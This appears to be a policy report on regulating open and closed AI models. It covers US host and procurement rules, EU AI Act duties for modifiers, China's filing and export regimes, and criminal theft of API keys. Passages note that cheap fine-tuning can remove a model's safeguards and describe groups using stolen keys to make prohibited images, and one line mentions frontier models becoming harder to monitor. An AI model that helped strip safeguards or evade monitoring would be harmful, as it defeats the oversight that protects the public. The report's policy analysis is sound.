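Supporters of regulating hosts answer the problem of copies by arguing that a frontier model needs so much hardware that only a few companies can run it. As a rough check, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes 500 gigabytes of memory. That fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which together hold 640 gigabytes.

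K3 stores most of its weights at about half a byte each, so its 2.8 trillion parameters should take up about 1,400 gigabytes. The published files are somewhat larger, probably because some parts are stored more precisely.

| Model | Size of weights | Minimum number of 80 GB chips | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at half a byte | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |
| K3 at half a byte | 1,400 GB | 18 | 3 |
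| K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 20 | 3 |

Three such servers would leave 360 gigabytes for the model's working memory. Newer chips reduce the number of servers needed. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists the Blackwell generation as supported hardware, and Dell offers a server with Blackwell B300 chips for the model. A B300 has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them has about 2,300 gigabytes, enough to run K3.

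Few people have such a machine at home, but many organizations can buy one or rent the equivalent. If an 80-gigabyte chip rents for $4 an hour, 24 of them cost about $2,300 a day. A mid-sized company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford that. Someone willing to wait for slow answers could spend less by keeping most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, since K3 uses only a small part of them for each token. Serving millions of customers or retraining the model takes far more hardware.

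The reply is therefore correct only for companies that offer K3 to the public at scale. A rule that regulates a few dozen large hosts could cover most casual users, but it would miss thousands of organizations that could run a private copy, including the ones with the skill to do serious harm.

### American cloud companies

Moonshot's terms of use require companies that resell K3 and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a contract, which makes large hosts easier to find. Graham and Xu write that almost every cloud platform that resells models earns more than that. Treasury sanctions could make these contracts illegal, and a host would then have to drop K3 or break Moonshot's terms by selling it without one. Sanctions would less clearly affect a company that uses K3 internally, because it signs no contract and pays nothing. The 1977 emergency-powers law behind many sanctions also exempts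 informational materials, and a court might have to decide whether model weights released for free qualify.

A rule could instead let hosts offer K3 if they meet certain conditions. A host that runs the model for customers can screen requests and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access are often best placed to act, and this is persuasive for K3 because its safeguards are so weak.

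The liability order that officials considered in 2025 was too blunt for this purpose. No host can guarantee the security of a general-purpose model, so a cautious company would stop offering Chinese models. A duty to take specific measures would be easier to meet and to check.

Cloud companies also rent bare servers, on which customers install their own software. The cloud company knows who pays the bill but usually doesn't inspect what runs on the machine, and many customers would object if it did. A customer could rent three servers, with 24 chips in total, load K3 and avoid every screening rule. The government could require cloud companies to identify such customers, but few would stand out because 24 chips is an ordinary order. Customers could also still use foreign clouds.

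### Government and corporate buyers

A rule for buyers restricts what certain customers may use, so enforcing it does not require finding every copy of a model. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, 2026, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill, which is before the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee, resembles the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025. That act would have the government list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and restrict federal agencies' use of it, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

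The government controls its own devices and budgets, so this is the easiest of the four kinds of rule to enforce. An agency could block the models on its computers and refuse to pay a vendor that used them. The rule could also affect products sold outside government. If Harvey wanted to sell to a federal agency, it might have to build a second product on another model or give up K3. A vendor with many government customers would probably rather give up K3 than maintain two products.

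Enforcing the ban on purchases would depend on honest vendors, because a model that an American company has retrained and renamed may give the purchasing agency no obvious sign of its origin. Vendors would have to certify which model they started from, with penalties for lying. Congress would also have to decide how much retraining, if any, turns a Chinese model into an American one.

Such a law could protect federal data and reduce the government's dependence on software whose developers answer to the Chinese government. It would not restrict hackers who have downloaded K3 or private companies that sell nothing to the government.

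## The EU AI Act and companies that adapt or use models

The European Union's AI Act regulates private companies that use AI, whoever developed the model. It assigns duties along the whole chain, from the developer to the company that uses a finished product, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, restrict a model's access to the market. The Act is not a developer license, because no official has to approve a general-purpose model before its developer trains or releases it, but it is a good test of whether a law can cover the companies that such a license would miss.

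### Who has which duties

In EU law, a *provider* is a company that develops a model and offers it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must, wherever it is based, keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

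Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute that have similar abilities. The provider must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. This is a form of registration, because the Commission cannot refuse the filing. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the only result is that the extra duties apply.

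The Commission's strongest power applies after a model is released. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a closed model, these powers come close to the power to withdraw a license. For an open model, the Commission can stop the provider from distributing it but cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

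The Act has separate rules for AI *systems*, the finished products built around models. A system is high-risk if companies use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, or as a safety component in certain regulated products.

| Company | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | AI Office, a part of the Commission |
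| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | AI Office |
| Company that builds a high-risk system | Risk management, documentation, design for human oversight | Usually a national authority |
| Corporate user of a high-risk system | Human oversight, monitoring, record-keeping | Usually a national authority |

The table has no separate row for downstream modifiers because their duties depend on how much they change the model and what they do with the result.

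### The exemption for open models

Providers of open-source models are exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training content.

To meet the conditions, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the terms of use must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model for free. The European Commission's examples of terms that don't qualify include a ban on commercial use and a requirement to get a separate agreement once a product reaches a certain number of users.

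The argument for the exemption, that an open developer has already published most of what the documentation would contain, is only partly true, because weights reveal little about the training data. Open developers are also exempt from appointing a representative, so one based in Asia or America can publish a modest open model without naming anyone in Europe whom the authorities could contact about enforcement.

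Open models lose the exemption if they pose systemic risk, as Kimi K3 probably does. At its size, K3 would have passed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after roughly 16 trillion tokens of training, and the Commission's examples include a far smaller model trained on 36 trillion. The threshold in the American bill of 2025 is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the EU threshold probably covers K3 even if that bill would not. Moonshot's terms would probably disqualify K3 from the exemption anyway, because they restrict resale by large companies.

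### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify how much a company must change a model before it becomes the provider of a new one. In its guidelines, the Commission says the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

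Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at about six FLOP per parameter for each token. The threshold for modifying this model is a third of that, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/33,000 of the threshold.

| Tokens used in fine-tuning | Computation (FLOP) | Share of original training |
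|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 10% |
| 3.3 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The model in the example is not presumed to have systemic risk, so its threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 42 times lower than for a modifier who knows the original figure. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens would be a provider if it could not estimate the original computation, but would be far below the threshold if it could. The 100-million-token job would be well below both thresholds.

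A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also test the new version, reduce its risks and report incidents.

When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to meet the test and said it might revise the guidelines as companies used more computation to adapt models. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have changed the one-third figure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

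### Why small changes matter

The amount of compute used to modify a model is an especially poor measure of the modification's danger, because fine-tuning on a handful of examples can undo a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about a billionth of the compute used in its original training. Any compute threshold low enough to cover that change would also cover practically every company that fine-tunes a model.

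Under the Commission's general principle, a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing a model's systemic risk, and stripping the safeguards from a very capable model could do that. The one-third test is only indicative, so the AI Office could try to treat such a modifier as a provider even though the change took very little computation. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass one third. A company that relied on that sentence would have a good defense.

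Developers can also stay below the Act's thresholds through distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one. The European Commission does not require a company to count the computation used to train the larger model. The company must count the computation used to generate private training data, but that may be small by comparison. A distilled model could therefore have some of the abilities of a model with systemic risk and still fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could designate the model individually once someone noticed its abilities.

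Lowering the threshold would burden both companies and the AI Office. If the Commission cut it from a third to 0.001 percent of the original model's training compute, a company that fine-tuned on slightly more than 100 million tokens would become a provider. This would mean some extra paperwork for an ordinary model. But if the model posed systemic risk, a firm that had only taught it to translate repair manuals might have to assess whether its version could help someone build a biological weapon. The firm would probably lack the experts and the information about the original training to do this. The AI Office would have to sort through many filings, most of them about harmless changes, and people who remove safeguards on purpose would be the least likely to file.

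### A bank that fine-tunes a model for lending

Suppose a German bank downloads the 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens from its loan records, and uses it to help decide who gets a loan. The original developer remains the model's provider. If it released the model before August 2, 2025, it has until August 2, 2027 to meet its duties, so the bank may be using the model before the developer has published a training summary.

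The bank builds a lending system around the model and puts that system into service, so it is likely to be the provider of the *system* as well as its corporate user, though it does not become a model provider. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems state that human involvement does not change the classification, so the bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer approve each decision. Splitting the software into several parts that jointly influence the decision doesn't change the classification either.

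A few rules already apply to the bank. It must not use AI for prohibited practices such as social scoring, and since August 2, 2026, a chatbot that discusses loans with customers has to identify itself as AI. EU data protection law covers the personal data in the loan records.

Most of the bank's duties under the AI Act begin later. In July 2026, the EU passed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses, including lending, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. From then on, the bank will have to manage the system's risks, check its data, keep records and assign competent people to oversee it. It will normally assess for itself whether the system conforms to the law, without waiting for an official's approval. It will also have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it and notify the authority of the results.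 Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until January 15, 2027.

The second postponed date, August 2, 2028, applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, so it does not affect the bank. A company that fine-tuned the same model for a surgical robot would have until then to comply.

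The delay may leave a lasting gap. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the high-risk rules will apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using its lending system in November 2027 could stay outside the rules until it significantly redesigns the system. Some banks keep software for many years, and the delay gives them a reason to start using systems before the rules apply and to avoid major changes afterwards.

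The AI Office supervises the developer of the model, while national authorities supervise most systems built on other companies' models. For lending, the national authority is normally the one that already supervises the bank. That authority is well placed to enforce the Act because it inspects the bank regularly and has leverage over it, since a bank needs a license to operate.

The bank's duties are also the same whether the model came from California, Paris or Beijing. But they protect loan applicants from careless or unfair decisions, which is a different problem from the one most developer licenses address. The bank's duties do not affect someone who downloads the same model to write malware.

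### An American product built on a Chinese model

The Act could divide responsibility across borders. Suppose Harvey offers a law firm in Paris its legal model Tenet, which is based on Kimi K3.

Moonshot would usually be the provider of K3. The European Commission counts making a model available for download in the EU as placing it on the market, and it treats the company that uploaded the model, rather than the download site, as the provider. Moonshot would therefore have to notify the Commission about K3, test the model for safety and report incidents to the Commission.

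Harvey would become a provider of a general-purpose model only if it had changed K3 enough. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used to train K3, so Harvey might have to rely on the fixed threshold for models with systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At K3's size, that corresponds to training on about 5.3 trillion tokens, far more than a company would normally use to adapt a model to legal work. A tool that helps lawyers draft contracts is probably not high-risk either, since the Act's category for the justice system mainly concerns courts. The Act would therefore place most of the duties on Moonshot, which European officials would find harder to compel than Harvey.

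The Commission could fine Moonshot, but collecting the fine could be difficult if the company has few assets in Europe. It could also request that Moonshot withdraw K3 from the European market, but Article 93 concerns requests to providers, and Harvey would still have its copy of the weights.

A foreign developer might avoid responsibility by clearly forbidding use of its model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if another company puts the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. This gives the authorities a company they can find, but the company may be unable to fulfill some of its new duties, such as summarizing training data it has never seen. A cautious business would therefore choose another model.

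### More companies than anyone can inspect

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be above it. The Commission considers a model general-purpose at roughly that threshold. Many of the models come from the same developers, and a small office can keep track of a group this size.

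There are far more modified models, with about 300,000 altered versions of Llama and Qwen alone by August 2025. Many are minor variants or hobby projects that no business uses, so this count overstates the regulatory problem, but it also excludes versions that companies keep private.

Corporate users are even harder to count, because a company can start using a model without telling any authority. Inspecting even a small group of them would take a long time. If 10,000 European companies used AI for high-risk purposes and each inspection took one inspector a week, 100 inspectors would need about two years to visit them all once, and many of the companies would have changed their systems by then.

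Authorities can inspect a sample of companies, follow up complaints, and rely on the fear of fines to influence the rest. Governments regulate restaurants this way, and most food is still safe to eat. The approach works reasonably well for companies with a reputation to lose. The notifications about fundamental rights will also give authorities a list of some high-risk users, including banks. But a careless company that doesn't realize its hiring software counts as high-risk is unlikely to send a notification, and sampling may take years to find it.

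Cutting off a closed model, as happened in June 2026, affects all of its corporate users at once. Inspection is slower but more precise, since an authority can stop one bank's lending system without disrupting the other businesses that use the same model.

### Acting through the original developer

Supervising so many companies is difficult, which is one reason to give more duties to the few that supply them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with those who modify models: regulate them directly, require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. The paper's term "downstream developer" includes people who fine-tune a model and people who improve it by connecting it to other software.

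Rules that apply directly to modifiers would cover whoever creates the new risk. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and one set of rules would suit few of them. They may also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. The original developer has more money and knowledge and is easier to find, although it can't foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues conclude that rules on original developers will be necessary, and that governments should add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

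Their case is strongest for closed models. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer can reject harmful training data, test the result and close the account, and a law could require all three. The developer of an open model can act only before release. If that developer is also abroad and ignores the Commission, the EU has to turn to the companies that host, adapt or use the model.

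Williams and colleagues warn that developers who bear responsibility for other people's changes to their models may forbid too many changes, which would also hurt honest modifiers. For example, a hospital supplier might no longer be allowed to adapt a model to medical notes because the developer did not want to examine the supplier's data.

One duty they suggest for modifiers is testing an altered model for new dangerous capabilities. The EU could require this of businesses that sell or publish altered versions of models with systemic risk, however much computation they used, and add a standard check that the safeguards still work. If the original developer had to supply the tests, small companies could afford to run them. This would catch a business that had weakened the safeguards by accident, which the one-third test would miss, but not an anonymous person who had removed them deliberately.

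### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaching them until August 2, 2026. It has so far concentrated on developers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

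The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions.

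In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These requests do not show whether the Commission will use its stronger powers. As of late November, it did not appear to have fined a model provider under the Act or restricted a model. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

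Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Meta's refusal does not exempt it from the law, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The Commission has said that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

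Companies that build on other people's models can now report suspected violations by the model's provider through a new channel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The German bank could use it if a developer refused to supply required documentation. The channel is useful because customers may notice missing information long before an official does, though a company that depends on its supplier may hesitate to complain.

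A ban that took effect on December 2 covers companies that modify or use AI models as well as the largest developers. It prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell a system for this purpose, sell one without reasonable measures to prevent this use, or use one to make such images. The ban has no compute threshold, so a company that fine-tunes an open image model on a few hundred pictures can violate it.

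## China's registration of public AI services

In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public has to file it with the internet regulator, which had accepted more than 1,200 services by the end of October 2026. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets a company launch a chatbot without prior permission. China's filing requirement is the nearest thing to a working permission system for AI at national scale, and it covers many small companies that a license for frontier developers would miss. But it applies only to public services, so a developer doesn't have to file to train a model or publish the weights abroad.

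### Which services have to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, issued the rules with six other central agencies in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

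The CAC reads that condition broadly and treats even a phone's built-in assistant as a service that should file. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence and its equivalents from Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi. These models run on the user's own device, where a government usually has little control over software, but phone makers install them and are easy for officials to find.

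### What companies test, and who can refuse them

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, has set the basic safety requirements since November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

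A company has to check its training data for such material and then test the finished model. It needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. A third set contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so a company can't pass by building a model that refuses everything.

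These tests mainly measure what a model says and don't measure whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a company's network. The pass mark would also be too lenient for such dangers, because a regulator may be able to tolerate some offensive or inaccurate answers in every hundred, but not a few working recipes for a pathogen.

A company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the system as a licensing regime, which fits the full procedure better than "filing" because officials review the material before they accept a service and can withhold acceptance. The CAC's public list includes only accepted services, so outsiders can't tell how many applications officials turned down, or whether the reasons were political or technical.

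Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average review to two months by advising applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They had completed filings for 216 models by then. Two months is less than critics of licensing might expect, though it is twice the maximum early-access period in the White House framework. Even with this wait, Chinese companies have continued to launch services in large numbers.

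### The lighter procedure for apps built on filed models

Most companies that put AI into a product use someone else's model. If a company's app calls a model that has completed the national filing, the company only has to register the app with the local cyberspace office. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the full filing covers the model's origin, training data and safeguards, while registration mainly establishes who runs the app, which model it calls and how the operator will meet its own safety duties.

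Many companies assume the model developer's filing covers them too. The guide describes a company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product through a filed model's interface and considered itself exempt. Local officials disagreed during an inspection and made the company correct the omission.

A company that writes its own prompts or connects a filed model to a database of documents can normally use the lighter procedure. A company that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the public normally needs the full filing. Fine-tuning falls between these cases, and the CAC has not published a numerical threshold separating small changes from large ones. The guide suggests considering whether the company altered the weights, substantially changed the model's abilities and now controls the model independently.

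This test is vaguer than the EU's one-third criterion, so officials can demand a new filing after a modification that removes safeguards using little compute, which the EU criterion would usually not cover. But the vagueness also means that companies can't be sure in advance which procedure applies, and they have little room to argue with the agency that decides whether their product may operate.

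### Growth of the registers

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or features had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on November 20. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). One company can file several services, so the totals are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

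The totals published during the year show when the growth happened.

| Period | New filings per month | New app registrations per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 28 |
| January to April 2026 | 30 | 24 |
| May to August 2026 | 61 | 50 |
| September and October 2026 | 67 | 112 |

Both rates roughly doubled after April, and app registrations then doubled again. The CAC had begun a campaign against unfiled services at the end of April, so enforcement probably persuaded many companies to comply. The market was also growing, so enforcement can't explain all of the increase. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June.

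### App stores and platforms as inspectors

The four-month campaign's first target was unfiled models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動*. By early July, authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. They had also suspended 26,000 accounts and removed 1,300 AI-related goods from online shops.

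The 14,000 products are more than six times the total number of services and apps on the two registers in October. The CAC has not said how many of them it removed for failing to file. Others had weak content filters or didn't label AI-generated material, and some may have been tiny agents with hardly any users. Even so, a great many products appear to have been breaking the rules almost three years after the rules took effect.

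App stores and other platforms helped officials find these products. Huawei added a check of AI filings to its app store's review process. In 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office directed 15 platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the shopping site Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products and the advertisements and tutorials promoting them. By June, platforms had taken 2,700 agents offline under the office's direction, according to Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025*.

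The filing number makes this division of labor possible. An app must display the name and filing or registration number of the model it uses, either prominently or on its product page. An app store employee can check that number against a public list in a minute, without knowing anything about machine learning. The store has a strong reason to check, because its business depends on the regulator's goodwill.

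Foreign services are harder to reach this way. Under Article 20 of the 2023 rules, the CAC can have network operators and other bodies take technical measures against a service from abroad that breaks Chinese law. China's internet filters already block ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't offer it in mainland China, so it is hard to say how much the AI rules add.

Other governments could copy part of this system. Apple and Google could check a license number before listing an app, and Apple has already completed a Chinese filing for its own AI. A government could then supervise a few stores closely and leave the first check of thousands of apps to them, which would partly address the worry about the number of downstream companies. Store checks would not cover apps that people open in a web browser. To stop unlicensed ones, a government would have to order hosts to remove websites and network operators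 to block foreign ones, which most democracies do only in narrow circumstances. The Chinese system also gives officials power over which political opinions a chatbot may express, and a democratic version would have to leave that out.

### Research and internal use

The 2023 rules do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Without a filing, a laboratory can train a model of any size, a bank can give its employees a private chatbot, and a Chinese company can offer a service only to foreign customers. Other laws on data and network security still apply to them, but the 2023 rules do not require an official to approve their models.

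The CAC's draft of April 2023 had less explicit limits. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) counts the exclusion of research and internal use among the final version's improvements. The CAC published the draft, but it issued the final version with other agencies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the ministries responsible for science and industry. These agencies have reason to care about the cost to developers, which makes industrial policy a plausible explanation for the exclusion, though their involvement doesn't prove that they asked for it.

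The purpose of the rules is probably more important. The rules require a filing when a service can influence public opinion, and a model used only inside a laboratory does not reach the public. If officials had mainly feared that a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, they would have had little reason to exempt the laboratory that develops it.

Enforcement may also have mattered, since app stores can't check internal tools, but this is the weakest of the three explanations. The Chinese state knows who its leading AI developers are and can inspect their offices and servers when it wants to. It could have required a license for large training runs more easily than most governments.

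China's experience is therefore weak evidence about licensing dangerous capabilities. It shows that a government can make companies file thousands of consumer products if other companies control how those products reach the public. Filed services may also prevent some misuse. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that the developer MiniMax blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software. But a person who wants to attack a network can avoid these services by running an open model privately.

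### Open weights and the October export proposal

Moonshot needs a filing for a chatbot it offers to people in China, but the 2023 rules gave officials no equivalent check on the release of Kimi K3's weights, because publishing a model's weights does not in itself count as running a public AI service in China. If another company uses an unfiled open model for a public service in China, that company has to file. The requirement does not cover a company that uses the same weights for a public service in Brazil.

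The April campaign listed poor safety management of open-source models among its targets. The published results mention nine illegal open datasets that authorities took down, but no open models.

Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that China already had the power to limit open releases, so the absence of limits suggests that officials did not think the security risks justified them. Openness also won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, according to ChinaTalk, although it cost them revenue.

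Officials were reconsidering their approach by 2026. In a report that Transpacifica analyzes, Reuters said the commerce ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. The ministry then proposed export licenses on October 16. ChinaTalk reads the draft as covering any model that meets one of its three thresholds. On that reading, the threshold of two trillion parameters matters most for now, because four Chinese models already exceed it, while the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the computing threshold. A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but that model would still be covered if it ranked among the world's ten best.

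For open releases, the license may amount to little more than registration. According to the ministry's explanation, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), developers who open-source their AI technology will receive automatic licenses, with approval more or less on submission. Technology that is already public would need no license. Even if officials approve every release automatically, they would learn of each one in advance, and they could later end automatic approval for the most capable models.

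The interim registration that took effect with the proposal has not stopped DeepSeek and MiniMax, which registered and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state media account in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

Unlike the filing rules, the proposal also addresses dangerous capabilities directly. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a license to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model can do both to some degree, and it is unclear how much hacking ability a model would need before its export was banned.

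Some developers have become more cautious since then. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The companies may be preparing for the export rules, but Alibaba also had a commercial motive, since it can charge for access to a closed model. When Alibaba kept its best model closed on an earlier occasion, Transpacifica attributed the decision to business strategy.

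As of early December, the ministry does not appear to have adopted the final list. Even a strict version would apply only when technology leaves China. A Chinese company could still develop a model with strong hacking abilities and use it internally without a filing or an export license, because it would not be offering the model to the public or sending it abroad.

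## Criminal groups that steal access or run their own models

Companies file their chatbots with Chinese regulators to stay in business, but a criminal group has no such reason to apply for a license. Critics therefore often say that licensing would burden only honest people. However, few criminals develop AI models themselves. They steal access to a closed model, open an account and hide what they use it for, or run a model without safeguards. The first two methods depend on a company that a government can regulate, but running a model on their own computer does not.

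### Storm-2139 and stolen access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a long code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had stolen the keys from several customers, including American companies. Microsoft does not know how the thieves got every key, but it notes that programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish.

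Microsoft alleges that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, made thousands of harmful images with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group's members into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted and supplied it, and users who made the images.

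In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website the group relied on. After the case became public in January, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to American and foreign police.

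The complaint contains one side's allegations, but they are specific. It lists web addresses, places where the group stored its code, and the path each request took to Microsoft's servers. The size of the operation is less certain. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one service had more than 3,500 users, but the sender may have been a rival or a member with a reason to exaggerate.

A license would probably not have prevented the theft, because Microsoft already did much of what a licensing authority might have required. Customers had to give their real names and locations and meet eligibility criteria, and Microsoft filtered requests and looked for patterns of abuse. The thieves used the keys of customers who had passed the identity and eligibility checks, so stricter checks on new customers would not have stopped them and might have raised the price of stolen keys.

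License conditions could have helped more by protecting approved accounts. Microsoft advised customers to replace their keys regularly and to use a safer sign-in method for important work, but keys remained the default. An authority could have required the safer method, or set a deadline for providers to cancel a key after learning it had leaked.

The trade in stolen access has since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminal groups whose only aim is to steal AI access and sell it through brokers. TechAfrica News (2026) reports that Google has also found a black market supplied by exposed keys. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic labels GTG-50020, stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

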